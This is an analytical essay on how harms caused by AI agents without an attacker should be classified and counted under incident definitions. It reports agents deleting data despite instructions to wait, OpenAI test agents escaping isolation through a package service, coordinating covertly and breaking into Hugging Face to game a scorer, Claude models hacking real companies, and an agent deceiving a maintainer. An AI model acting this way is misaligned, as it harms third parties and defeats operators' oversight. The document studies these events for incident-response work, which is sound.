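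User error is easiest to recognise when the instruction, properly understood, asks for the harmful act. If a user types "delete everything from Rob" when he means Bob, a competent human assistant would probably delete Rob's emails. But the same assistant would not delete the originals if told to delete only duplicates.

In specification gaming, an agent meets the letter of its goal but not the intent. For example, an agent told to reduce the number of unread emails to zero might mark them all as read. Richard Mallah (2026), in *NIST RFI Response*, written for the Future of Life Institute, a research and policy organisation, describes similar behaviour in tests, where models search for the answers or exploit quirks of the test. Gaming belongs to the class discussed here when it takes place within the agent's permissions, but the class also includes behaviour that isn't gaming. The agent that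 edited the invitation, for instance, did deliver the message, and the only objection was to how it did so.

With misalignment, the deciding feature is the goal that the agent pursues. Mallah describes a "synthetic insider threat", an agent that uses legitimate access to pursue aims of its own. It might collect data and credentials through a series of steps, each of which its permissions allow. A log of those steps could look just like a log of the salary example, since both would show an agent reading documents it was entitled to read. An investigator would need evidence about what the agent was trying to achieve. (Testers have an easier job, because they can decide in advance what the user is supposed to want.)

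Anthropic's filing is inconsistent about whether the agent is pursuing the user's goal. It says the agents in its examples are "pursuing the user's stated goal", but a few paragraphs later it describes the neglected case as a system that "simply pursues the wrong goal". The three conditions cover both cases. Anyone who wants to count misunderstandings separately from misalignment will also have to record the agent's apparent goal.

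The term "excessive agency" comes from OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of software security risks. *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* defines it as the vulnerability that allows damaging actions in response to a language model's "unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated outputs", whatever caused the model to malfunction. OWASP lists three root causes: tools that do more than the task requires, permissions that are too broad, and freedom to take serious actions without approval. One of its examples is an assistant that only needs to summarise a user's email but has a tool that can also send messages.

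Excessive agency is therefore a weakness in how a system is set up, which can exist for years before anything goes wrong, whereas the harm considered here is an event. OWASP's definition explicitly includes causes that involve no attacker, such as a poorly performing model, so it is another counterexample to the claim that the whole security field lacks the words. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that excessive agency rose from sixth place to third in the new edition of the list, which OWASP (2026) published in August. But the term doesn't fit the salary example, where the agent's access may have been no greater than its work required.

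Academic researchers have also proposed terms that come close to describing Anthropic's examples. *Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 50 papers and identifies nine kinds of security failure in agents. One is "instruction confusion", in which ambiguous or conflicting instructions lead an agent to violate intended constraints, and this covers the email deletion. Another, "tool misuse", includes using a tool in ways that violate its intended purpose, as the agent did with the invitation. "Side-effect amplification", in which harmless actions combine into a harmful chain, fits the salaries example less closely. The categories overlap and include attacks as well as accidents, so they could not be used to count failures that happen without an attacker. But they do show that the individual mechanisms are easier to name than Anthropic suggests.

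### Would tighter permissions solve the problem?

A sceptic could say that all these cases are ordinary failures of access control, as Amazon has said of one involving its own coding agent, Kiro. The Financial Times reported that Kiro caused an outage in December 2025 after deciding to "delete and re-create the environment", according to CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*. Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI", and that the same could have happened with any developer tool. A spokesperson told The Stack that an engineer had been using a role with "broader permissions than expected".

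The two accounts are compatible. The engineer's role made a deletion possible, and if the newspaper's sources are right, the agent decided to carry one out. Amazon sells Kiro, so it has an obvious reason to prefer the explanation based on the engineer's role, but that explanation is still a good one and leads directly to a remedy.

The remedy is least privilege, the principle that a program should have only the access its task requires. It would have prevented or limited the deletions described above. Grigorev has since turned on deletion protection and stopped letting agents run Terraform commands. Railway now delays deletions for 48 hours so that customers can reverse them, and Replit separated its development and production databases. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 misidentified a live database as a test one and destroyed it. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The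 database is destroyed. I am to blame"), presents the loss as a lesson in the danger of unrestricted permissions. Mallah goes further and calls excessive permissions granted for convenience a structural security failure, regardless of intent.

Least privilege also works for Anthropic's email example if the mail tool limits bulk deletion, for example by requiring confirmation to delete more than 50 messages a day. The agent could then delete the 12 emails, but an attempt to delete 478 would stop early. The limit has to apply to the daily total, because otherwise the agent could delete all 478 in ten batches. It helps only because the mistaken interpretation involves more emails than the correct one, so it wouldn't stop an agent from deleting the wrong 12.

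An administrator could prevent the calendar workaround by providing a tool that changes meeting times but not descriptions. But the agent could then no longer add an agenda, which many users would want it to do.

The salary example is different because permissions apply to individual documents, and the harm came from combining them. Keeping offer letters out of shared storage would prevent this particular deduction, but to rule out all such deductions, an administrator would have to consider what the documents reveal together. Twenty documents make 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, and the agent may also draw on public information that the administrator doesn't control. The administrator could also remove the agent's access to the budget, but then the agent could no longer help with it. Anthropic says that an agent meant to handle whatever a user asks "needs broader reach by design".

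After an agent causes harm, the claim that its permissions were too broad is true by definition, since tighter ones would have stopped whatever happened. A defender of least privilege can therefore always make this claim, but it doesn't help anyone set permissions in advance. To set them perfectly, an administrator would have to know everything the user would and wouldn't want. Chen and colleagues make a related point. They argue that conventional security assumes people can define acceptable behaviour before deployment, whereas much of an agent's behaviour takes shape while the system is running, and users' intentions are often underspecified.

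### Is the user responsible for an ambiguous instruction?

Anthropic says its examples are "not user errors", but the email deletion is a weak example. The most natural reading of "all emails from the last month and all emails from a specific person" is that both groups should be deleted. The agent followed that reading, and a careful human assistant might have done the same. If the user meant only emails in both groups, she worded the request badly.

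Before deleting anything, the agent could have reported that 478 emails matched, and the user would probably have noticed the mistake. Anthropic recommends that agents flag actions that are hard to undo, even when the instruction could be read as authorising them, though it adds that no method of doing this is fully reliable. An accurate report would record both the user's poor wording and the agent's failure to check as contributing causes.

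Agents have also acted against clear instructions, which ambiguity can't explain. In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest which emails she should archive or delete. According to TechBriefly (2026), she added "don't action until I tell you to". The agent deleted more than 200 emails anyway, and she had to run to her computer to stop it. It had worked well for weeks on a smaller test inbox. Lemkin's instruction to show him all proposed changes was just as clear.

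The other two examples in Anthropic's filing don't depend on an ambiguous instruction either. A user who asks an agent to pass on a message has said what she wants, but hasn't listed the ways it shouldn't be sent. Holding her responsible for that omission would mean expecting her to foresee every way the agent might find, when much of an agent's value comes from finding ways its user hasn't thought of.

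Whether a user wanted an outcome is a separate question from whether the user was at fault for it. Grigorev wrote of the DataTalks.Club deletion, "This incident was my fault". Tom's Hardware blamed improper supervision, and Fortune (2026) traced the deletion to a small set-up mistake on a new laptop. All three explanations are reasonable, and an investigator who recorded only the cause might file the deletion under any of them. But nobody disputes that Grigorev wanted to keep his database, so the investigator could record the deletion as permitted and unwanted without first deciding who was to blame.

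## Unauthorised actions without an attacker in 2026

In the PocketOS case, the agent deleted a database using a token that nobody had given it. This is an example of a second class of failure, in which an agent acts on a system it has no right to touch, although nobody told it to or tricked it into doing so. Unlike harm within permissions, this class involves access that the agent finds or takes for itself.

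Suppose the email agent needs to know when Bob is free, finds his password in an old message and opens his calendar. This access is unauthorised even if the user is pleased with the result, because the user has no right to open Bob's calendar. An investigator therefore has to establish what the agent's operator allowed and what the owner of whatever it touched allowed. Grigorev was both operator and owner when the coding agent destroyed his course platform.

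Two sets of cases that came to light in July 2026 are hard to classify under this definition because they happened while AI developers were testing how well their models could break into computers. The developers had told the agents to attack something, so whether the agents acted without instruction depends on how precisely the developers had specified the target. Acting without instruction is also a condition in the official definition of a control incident.

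### The Hugging Face intrusion

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing took over parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI published its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* on 26 August. On the same day, two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), based on six days' work on OpenAI's premises. They took no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI set the investigation's scope and could redact non-public information.

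The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark that asks an agent to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string, called a flag, as proof. Their instructions allowed them to use only one specified weakness. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block such work, to measure what the models could do. It had also tried to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another. Some of the tasks may be impossible. OpenAI found that no model had solved 198 of the 898, and that these made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents later discussed among themselves.

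The agents could install software packages through an internal OpenAI service, and they discovered they could also use it to leave each other messages. They then exploited a flaw in the service to reach the internet. There they found login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed, and they used these and weaknesses in Hugging Face's systems to break in. They ran commands on 41 of the production workers that process datasets for the company and downloaded four private code repositories.

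OpenAI had authorised each agent only to attack its assigned target, but the incident spans more than one class. According to Wijk and colleagues, posting on the message board required only the minimal permissions needed to install packages, so the posts were an unwanted use of access the agents already had. Once the agents exploited the flaw to get out, they were acting without authority.

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board, and about 700 of those agents joined the attack. Roughly 95 percent of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells.

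Many of the agents recognised that Hugging Face was off limits. One wrote in its reasoning that "the user only authorizes target server, not HF infra". Another noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, but also that its task was impossible and its peers were taking part. It concluded, "We should continue." At least one agent refused to take part, and another vetoed a proposal to email a dataset's owner, calling it social engineering. According to Wijk and colleagues, these concerns rarely changed what the agents did. A search of about 1,300 transcripts found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did so.

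### What the agents were trying to achieve

OpenAI and the outside investigators differ on what the models were trying to do. In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) described the models as "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym", and in August it still said they were trying to cheat by finding the solutions online. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored.

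Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task, so they already had the answers. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed the scorer would also read their transcripts to check whether they had used the specified weakness. They hoped Hugging Face held material that would help them fool this check. As Wijk and colleagues understand it, OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, and any agent could have passed by submitting the flag it had calculated.

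The two accounts overlap more than they seem to. Wijk and colleagues examined 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour and found that 97 showed interest in the scorer and 89 showed interest in solutions or in records of other agents' attempts. At least 86 (97 + 89 − 100) must therefore have shown both interests. The accounts disagree about which motive came first, and the evidence on that is weaker. Wijk and colleagues put the scorer first for about 60 percent of the agents and solutions or records first for about 30 percent, but they used GPT-5.6 Sol to sort the agents and had no time to check its work closely. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, and they could not rule out that its analysis was misleading.

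Neither motive explains why some agents gave up their own chance of passing. Agents near the end of their budgets volunteered for experiments that could wreck their runs, so that others could learn about the scorer. Of the 100 agents, 21 mentioned helping their peers or the group as a reason to join the attack. An agent that sacrifices its own task for another agent's is not narrowly focused on the goal its operator set. OpenAI thinks the agents probably learned to collaborate in improvised ways from training in which models did better by working together through an official tool.

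### The breaches that Anthropic disclosed

After OpenAI's first statement, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes six runs in which Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations. In each run, the model was attempting a capture-the-flag exercise, in which it had to break into a fictional company's machines and retrieve a flag. The prompt told it that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that supplied the test environment, meant that the machines were online.

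In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach its fictional target, but a real company's website shared the target's name. The model broke into the company's systems, extracted credentials and gained access to several hundred rows of production data. In all four runs, it eventually recognised that the system was real but continued the attack. In two of them, it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise.

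In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Fifteen real systems downloaded and ran it, including a scanner at a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get further into its infrastructure. Early in the run, the model had written that this would be a real attack, and "NOT okay", if the internet were real. But it then concluded that the environment was staged, partly because a calendar date was in 2026.

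In the remaining run, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It later worked out that the system had no connection to the exercise, concluded that the system was real and stopped.

None of the three organisations had given permission, so all three break-ins were unauthorised by the owners, whatever the models believed. Whether the operator had authorised them is less clear than in the Hugging Face case. OpenAI's agents had an explicit rule about how to reach the flag, but Anthropic had put no limits on where Claude could look for it. An agent that is told to break into a company, and has no reason to think it can reach a real one, has nearly been instructed to do what it did.

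Anthropic considers the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". Most of the evidence supports this conclusion, though it is convenient for the company that trained the models. The evidence is weakest for Opus 4.7. Anthropic writes that where a model recognised a system as real and kept going, the model assumed that this was part of the challenge, but Anthropic's account mentions that reasoning in only two of the four runs. Anthropic also concedes that Mythos 5 fell short of ideal behaviour whatever it believed, because it went to such lengths to publish the package, including trying to obtain money for a phone number.

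### Competing names for the same events

Hugging Face did not yet know who was responsible when it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July. The disclosure reported an "intrusion" by an "attacker" using an autonomous agent system and said the company had informed law enforcement. Hugging Face kept much of this language after OpenAI came forward. Its later reconstruction, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), counts about 17,600 "attacker actions".

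OpenAI's language changed more. In July it wrote of a "security incident" and an "unprecedented cyber incident". By 26 August, its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) described actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". Wijk and colleagues use "attack" and "hacking incident", and Fortune (2026) called the incident both a "cyberattack" and a "rogue AI incident".

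These words make different claims about cause and intention, and the evidence supports some of them better than others.

| Term | What it implies | Hugging Face case | Anthropic's cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach, intrusion | Someone entered without the owner's permission | Supported | Supported |
| Attack | The entry was deliberate and hostile | Deliberate, with no sign of a wish to do damage | Deliberate, but the models mostly took the targets for fictional ones |
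| Escape | The agent got past a barrier meant to hold it | Supported | Not supported, since the way out was open |
| Rogue | The agent had stopped serving its operator | Partly supported | Little support |
| Misconfiguration | A person set the system up wrongly | Doesn't explain the unknown flaw the agents exploited | Explains how the models got online |
| Reward hacking | The agent sought a good score by an unintended route | Supported | Little support, since most of the models thought they were doing the exercise |
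| Loss of control | People could not direct or stop the agent | Partly supported, for a time | Little support |

"Breach" and "intrusion" are the safest terms because they imply nothing about the intruder's intent. "Attack" implies more. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) adds "accidental", which leaves it unclear whose accident it was. OpenAI didn't intend the attack, but its agents deliberately uploaded malicious datasets. A Fortune (2026) article of 29 July went further, claiming that the AI "didn't know it was hacking", but the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues later read contradict this.

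The press used "escape" for both companies' agents, though only OpenAI's broke through anything. *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (Chan, 2026) makes the claim in its title, and Good Morning America's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations on their own* (2026) attributes the words "broken out" to Anthropic. In its post of 30 July, Anthropic uses those words only for OpenAI's models. The difference matters for responsibility because people will look first at the agent if it defeated an effective barrier, but at whoever was supposed to close the way if it was left open.

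"Rogue" suggests an agent that has turned against its operator or is working for itself. Chan (2026), in *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*, applies the term to OpenAI's models but not Anthropic's, which is a fair distinction. OpenAI's agents knowingly broke their instructions and tried to tamper with the record of their actions, and some worked for the group at the expense of their own tasks. However, they were almost always trying to deceive an automated scorer they believed existed, and Wijk and colleagues found only rare and weak signs that they tried to hide from people.

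OpenAI itself diagnosed the behaviour as reward hacking, which it defines as reaching a rewarded outcome in an unintended way, without doing the task as the evaluation's designers meant. This is close to specification gaming, except that these agents broke the letter of their task as well as its intent, by ignoring a written rule about which weakness to use. The larger problem is that "reward hacking" describes only the agent's relation to its test. OpenAI says that most of the cheating it sees is finding answers on public websites or in a project's version history. The term would cover both a model that looks up an answer and one that breaks into another company to get it, and the description would leave out Hugging Face.

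In AI safety, loss of control usually means that people can no longer direct a system or shut it down. OpenAI could shut its agents down, and did so within about a day of an alert on 19 July, but for most of the incident it did not know what they were doing. Hugging Face locked the remaining agents out of its own systems on 13 July. By then, many of the agents had stopped at the same moment for reasons that Wijk and colleagues could not establish. OpenAI had also lost some of its authority over its own infrastructure, where its responders had to remove 22 administrator accounts that models had created.

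### An intrusion for one company, a failure for the other

An unauthorised party had obtained Hugging Face's credentials and spread through its systems. Security teams already have terms and procedures for this, so Hugging Face did not need a new category. It closed the weaknesses, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced its credentials without knowing which model was involved or whether a person was behind the intrusion, and knowing would have changed little about the clean-up.

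OpenAI's own agents had carried out the intrusion, on its own computers, during a test it had set up, so there was no attacker to look for. Once OpenAI understood this, the useful remedies were to stop the evaluation, lock away the model and examine the training that had rewarded similar behaviour. Calling the event an intrusion would be accurate, but it would not lead anyone to those remedies.

OpenAI and Hugging Face discovered that they were describing the same event only when they compared evidence. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored elsewhere and contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the credentials while dealing with its own incident. An incident database could easily have listed the event twice, once as an attack by unknown people and once as a test that went wrong.

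The phrase "failure without an attacker" needs to specify whose point of view it describes. To the operator, nobody attacked or misused the agents, but to the victim, the agents were the attackers. Anthropic's cases include almost no account from the victims' side, because the two organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach by 30 July hadn't noticed anything.

### One failure or hundreds?

People who agree on the facts of the Hugging Face case still count the agents differently. Schneier refers to one agent in the title of his post, and so does Willison when he writes that OpenAI's agent broke out of its sandbox. OpenAI prefers "agent collective", while Wijk and colleagues count about 700 participants. One database could therefore record the event as a single entry and another database as 700 entries, without either being wrong.

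Treating each agent as a separate failure is difficult because the agents divided the intrusion among themselves. One asked on the message board whether anyone had Hugging Face credentials. Another found some and posted them, and later discovered how to make a Hugging Face server reveal its files. A third got the server to run commands and began coordinating the others. OpenAI also describes a run in which the agent only read stolen material that other agents had already placed in a public dataset. It never entered Hugging Face's production systems, so it is debatable whether it did anything unauthorised.

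The messages also complicate the condition that nobody instructed the agent. Of the 100 agents that Wijk and colleagues examined, 25 joined at least partly because of an assignment from another agent or a division of labour. Wijk and colleagues think agents may have taken such messages as instructions. An agent that did so looks hijacked when considered alone, since it followed text from a source its operator had not approved, but nobody outside the group had instructed the agents. The condition must therefore specify that no person gave the instruction, and investigators would still want to record which agents were following others.

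Responsibility is easier to assign here because OpenAI ran every agent on the board. It would be harder if several companies' agents shared a channel, since no single operator would have all the transcripts.

Counting incidents over time raises a similar problem. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found keys that earlier agents had left in the package service and used them to regain administrator access. OpenAI treats the activity against its own infrastructure as separate from the events that led to the Hugging Face intrusion, because that activity did not contribute to them. Someone who grouped events by what the agents passed on to each other might count both as one incident.

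Anthropic chose yet another unit, the affected organisation. That gives three incidents, whereas counting runs would give six and counting the misunderstanding about internet access would give one. Its rule counts one organisation for the malicious package and omits the 14 other systems that ran the code.

### Were these simply failures of containment?

A security engineer might reply that none of this requires a new category, because people failed to contain software they knew to be dangerous. That view has plenty of support. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) makes the case in its title, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs of trouble. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders traced suspicious activity to agents that were using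 the package service as a message board, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. Anthropic accepts that checking the internet connections before the tests began would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

Better containment would probably have prevented both sets of incidents, but "containment failure" describes what people did and omits what the agents did once they were out. Anthropic's three models were all online because of the same misunderstanding, which let them reach real companies. When the evidence suggested that their targets were real, Opus 4.7 carried on, Mythos 5 explained the evidence away and the research model stopped. The shared misunderstanding can't explain these differences. Anthropic rightly warns that this was not a controlled comparison, since the scenarios differed as well as the models. Still, anyone choosing between the models would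 want to know how each had behaved, and a record of only the cause would give all three the same entry.

According to The Decoder, METR has called on AI companies to log these incidents systematically and to investigate the "motives" behind the most serious ones, including how training produced those motives.

The objection is strongest for Anthropic's cases, where false information about the models' surroundings led to most of the harm. It is weaker for Hugging Face, because many of those agents recognised that they were exceeding their permitted limits.

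The objection fails for an earlier and much smaller event in OpenAI's technical report. On 13 May, an agent in a training run needed a file it could not find. OpenAI had given this run access to the internet, so the agent didn't have to break out of anything. It searched the Hugging Face website, then tried to find the file using a token that somebody had accidentally exposed. Someone could reply that OpenAI should have blocked that too, but this is true after any failure, as is the complaint that permissions were too broad.

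## What counts as an incident in standards and law

An organisation that labels an event an incident normally has to preserve evidence and tell the people affected, and it may have to notify the government. Official definitions use different criteria, such as who had authority, what was damaged and who gave the instruction, so an agent's harmful act can be an incident under one definition but not another.

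### The federal definition and "lawful authority"

*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi et al., April 2025) is the current edition of SP 800-61, NIST's guide to handling cybersecurity incidents. It takes its definition of an incident from the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 (FISMA). *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026) describes the guide's audience as every organisation's incident-response team, so FISMA's wording matters well outside the federal government.

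Anthropic picks out two tests in the definition, that the event occurs "without lawful authority" and that it jeopardises confidentiality, integrity or availability. It argues that neither test fits an agent that acts against its operator's wishes but within its permissions. Its example for the first test is the agent that passed a message through a calendar invitation: "The user granted calendar access, and the agent used it." It says the three properties in the second test describe the state of data, while the harm often lies in what an agent does in the world. Microsoft made a similar complaint to NIST, according to Wallsten and Oh Lam's round-up of the comments.

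"Lawful authority" must mean more than valid credentials. When hidden text in Bob's email makes the agent send the week's calendar to a stranger, the agent also uses access that the user granted, but nobody would conclude that the stranger obtained the calendar lawfully. An investigator therefore has to ask on whose behalf the agent was acting and for what purpose.

Honest mistakes are harder to classify. Suppose a bookkeeper has the company's payment card and instructions to buy four chairs. If she buys herself a television, she has exceeded her authority, even though the card works. If she misreads the note and buys 40 chairs, the answer is less clear, because she was trying to carry out the order. Anthropic's email example, in which the agent deletes 478 messages when the user meant only 12, is closer to the chair mistake. Anthropic says only that such an agent is "arguably" acting with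 lawful authority, and the phrase "lawful authority" doesn't support a much firmer conclusion.

The result of the second test depends on how strictly someone reads it. Anthropic says the agent that worked out employees' salaries did not breach confidentiality "in the technical sense", since it was allowed to read every document it used. That is right if confidentiality applies only to documents, but if it applies to the information in them, the agent breached it by obtaining what the administrator had tried to keep from it.

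A better example for Anthropic's argument comes from one of its own models. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive of the security vendor Mitiga cites Anthropic's disclosure that the model sent a fabricated tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Sending a false tip doesn't expose a secret or stop a computer from working, and calling it damage to the integrity of police records stretches a term meant for improper changes to data.

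Anthropic says the definition "centers on" the two phrases it quotes, so other events may also qualify. If the statute also counts breaches of an organisation's security or acceptable-use policies, an agent that broke its employer's written rules could cause an incident even if neither phrase applied. The email deletion would still be hard to include, because the agent broke no such rule.

The examples in SP 800-61 do support Anthropic's argument. Anthropic reports that all seven begin with the words "an attacker", and that the detection advice concentrates on unauthorised access, stolen credentials and unusual network traffic. Examples influence what people prepare for, even though they don't narrow a definition. A response team that watches for those signs may miss an agent using a valid account for something its operator would have forbidden.

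### Definitions that treat AI as the target

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has used a definition that, as quoted by SecurityWeek, has no authority test. In an exercise with more than 50 AI experts at a Microsoft facility in Virginia, the agency covered incidents that jeopardise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system, of "any other system enabled and/or created by the AI system", or of information stored on either. The incident also had to disrupt the system's behaviour seriously enough to require intervention.

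The definition has no authority test, so an agent's valid credentials don't rule out an incident. But it covers only damage to the AI system or to something the system created. If a hospital's agent wiped patient records from a database that existed before the agent did, the loss would fall outside the definition, even though it is what the hospital cares about most.

NIST was using a similar approach in May 2026. Nelson listed several roles that AI can play in an incident and noted that "victim or target" was the one that met a working definition shared with a CISA playbook. The White House had set a broader task. Its AI Action Plan, quoted on a slide in *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), calls for planning to minimize the impact on critical services "if systems fail", which can happen without an attack.

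### What makes a control incident

NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, published on 16 October 2026, defines a "control incident". According to National Law Review, the AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas an ordinary cybersecurity incident targets a system or its information. An event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another organisation's computers.

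The definition begins with "one or more SI agents" (SI is the government's current term for AI). The Hugging Face break-in, which involved 700 agents, can therefore count as a single incident. The definition has no rule for when one incident ends and another begins, so it doesn't determine whether OpenAI's trouble on 19 July was a new incident.

The definition requires the agents' actions to be "significant" but sets no threshold for significance. The agencies recommend severity scoring, so an organisation could set its own threshold, but organisations with different thresholds would report different numbers of incidents from identical events.

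The actions must also be "uninstructed", meaning that neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed the agent to take them. This leaves out ordinary users who are neither operators nor adversaries. Suppose an employee innocently asks the company's agent for a colleague's salary, which the company has told the agent not to reveal. If the agent reveals it, a literal reading of the definition makes the answer uninstructed, even though the employee asked for it.

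Finally, the actions must compromise "explicit or implicit policies, controls, or security measures" that the operator imposed to define the scope of the task or to ensure human oversight. Including implicit rules is useful because people seldom write down everything an agent shouldn't do, and a definition limited to written rules would miss much of the harm that Anthropic describes. But implicit rules are hard to apply because they have to be inferred, often after something has gone wrong, when the operator has an incentive to remember the rule as existing or not.

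The definition doesn't require damage to data. National Law Review lists the guidance's examples from outside cybersecurity, which include unauthorised financial transactions, unauthorised communications with outsiders and unauthorised operation of physical machinery. The false tip to the police fits the communications example well, provided nobody told the model to send it. The guidance also gives the example of exploiting a weakness created by human error. This partly answers the objection that such events are simply failures of containment, because an agent's use of an exposed system can still be a control incident even if a person left the system exposed by mistake.

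### Anthropic's examples under the new definition

The salary example probably qualifies if the deduction was significant and nobody asked for it. The administrator made it fairly clear that salaries were outside the agent's task by barring it from the human resources system, and the agent got around that limit without breaking into anything.

The calendar invitation qualifies only if the administrator withheld email access deliberately, as a control on what the agent could send. The settings don't show whether this was the intent, so an investigator would need to interview the administrator or find a record of the decision.

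The email deletion probably doesn't qualify. The user told the agent to delete emails, and it deleted the ones her words described. She had a narrower task in mind, but an ambiguous request is hard to call a policy, control or security measure. So the new category seems to leave out Anthropic's first example of a harm that existing frameworks had no category for.

Summer Yue's agent deleted more than 200 emails after she had told it to do nothing until she approved. That instruction was an explicit measure to ensure human oversight, and the agent ignored it, so the event fits the definition if the loss was significant. Anthropic's hypothetical user loses more, 466 emails that she wanted to keep, but her case probably doesn't fit. The definition covers agents that override people's control over them, and an agent can do a great deal of damage while trying to respect that control.

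The definition refers to "the operator", but a test run by an outside company may have two operators. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* describes an OpenAI test, run with Irregular, that resembles Anthropic's runs with Opus 4.7. The model attacked a real site that had the same name as its fictional target, treating the site as part of the exercise.

OpenAI and Irregular presumably both wanted the attack confined to the exercise, so the model crossed an implicit limit. Its action is harder to call uninstructed, because it had been told to attack a target of that name. SC Media warns against treating this kind of failure, which came from a misconfigured environment, as the same story as the Hugging Face break-in, which came from an escape through a previously unknown flaw. A database that recorded both only as "control incident" might obscure this difference.

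### Whom the guidance covers

The agencies wrote the guidance mainly for organisations that train or evaluate "highly capable SI agents on long-horizon tasks with limited human supervision", but say it may also apply to organisations that deploy such agents. CISA's description, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, particularly emphasises agents that are not yet deployed and have reduced safeguards, and other high-risk systems that aren't public. A small firm that uses an agent to tidy its mailbox is not the main audience, but it could still use the definition.

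Mitiga's co-founder and chief operating officer argues in TechRadar that the guidance leaves two gaps. One is that it treats an agent's behaviour as instructed when it results from prompt injection or a deliberately backdoored model. The agencies' wording supports this reading, because "any adversarial source" covers an attacker who hides commands in an email as well as one who tampers with the model.

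A hijacked agent that sends a calendar to a stranger falls outside this category, but it has still caused an ordinary cybersecurity incident. National Law Review notes that the guidance tells organisations to meet all their existing reporting obligations. Keeping the categories separate is also useful because measuring how often agents exceed their instructions by themselves requires excluding cases where an attacker was directing them.

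The exclusion causes difficulties at the start of an investigation. A company that finds its agent copying files to an unknown server may not know for weeks whether hidden instructions in text caused this. Meanwhile, it has to revoke the agent's credentials and look for anything the agent left behind, whatever the cause. The category is therefore more useful for classifying an incident at the end of an investigation than for deciding whether to start one.

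The other gap he identifies is in monitoring. The guidance lists the model, harness, host and network as the layers to watch, and he objects that it omits the accounts, tokens and other credentials a deployed agent acts through. Logs of how an agent uses these credentials also provide evidence from a source other than the agent.

His broader complaint is that the guidance overlooks victims. He points out that none of the organisations affected by the incidents on his list was training or evaluating an agent at the time, so none belonged to the guidance's main audience. That is true of Hugging Face, which was neither testing nor deploying the agents that broke in. But according to National Law Review, the guidance does tell organisations to notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised or exploited, including third parties that were not the final target, and to share timelines and transcripts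 with their response teams.

A narrower form of the criticism is fair, because the guidance treats victims as people to be informed and gives them little to do themselves. The executive recommends that victims treat each agent as an account holder, record what it does in their systems and report its intrusions as ordinary cybersecurity incidents. Mitiga stands to gain if companies adopt this kind of monitoring, but the advice is sensible. Reporting intrusions this way needs no new definition, because a victim can recognise unauthorised access without knowing what the agent was trying to achieve.

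### Near misses and actual harm

The guidance also defines a "control near-miss", which National Law Review describes as an event that did not become an incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. An event becomes an incident when the agent compromises the operator's limits, even if no one is harmed.

Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* explains that the OECD separates AI incidents, which involve actual harm, from hazards, which could plausibly lead to harm.

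Eurasia Review reports that in a July 2026 test by the UK's AI Security Institute, one agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and used false identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and investigators found no resulting harm. This was a hazard under the OECD's distinction, but Eurasia Review treats it as a near miss.

Under the American definition it was probably a full incident. By the time the maintainer refused, the agent had deceived a real person, and the institute had not intended the exercise to involve one. This again depends largely on the word "implicit", because the institute had deliberately given its agents access to the open internet. It would have been a clearer near miss if the agent had tried to contact the maintainer but the connection had been blocked. The US agencies recommend preserving records of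 rejected actions and tool calls where an investigation needs them, and these records may be the only evidence of such an attempt.

### Four events under four definitions

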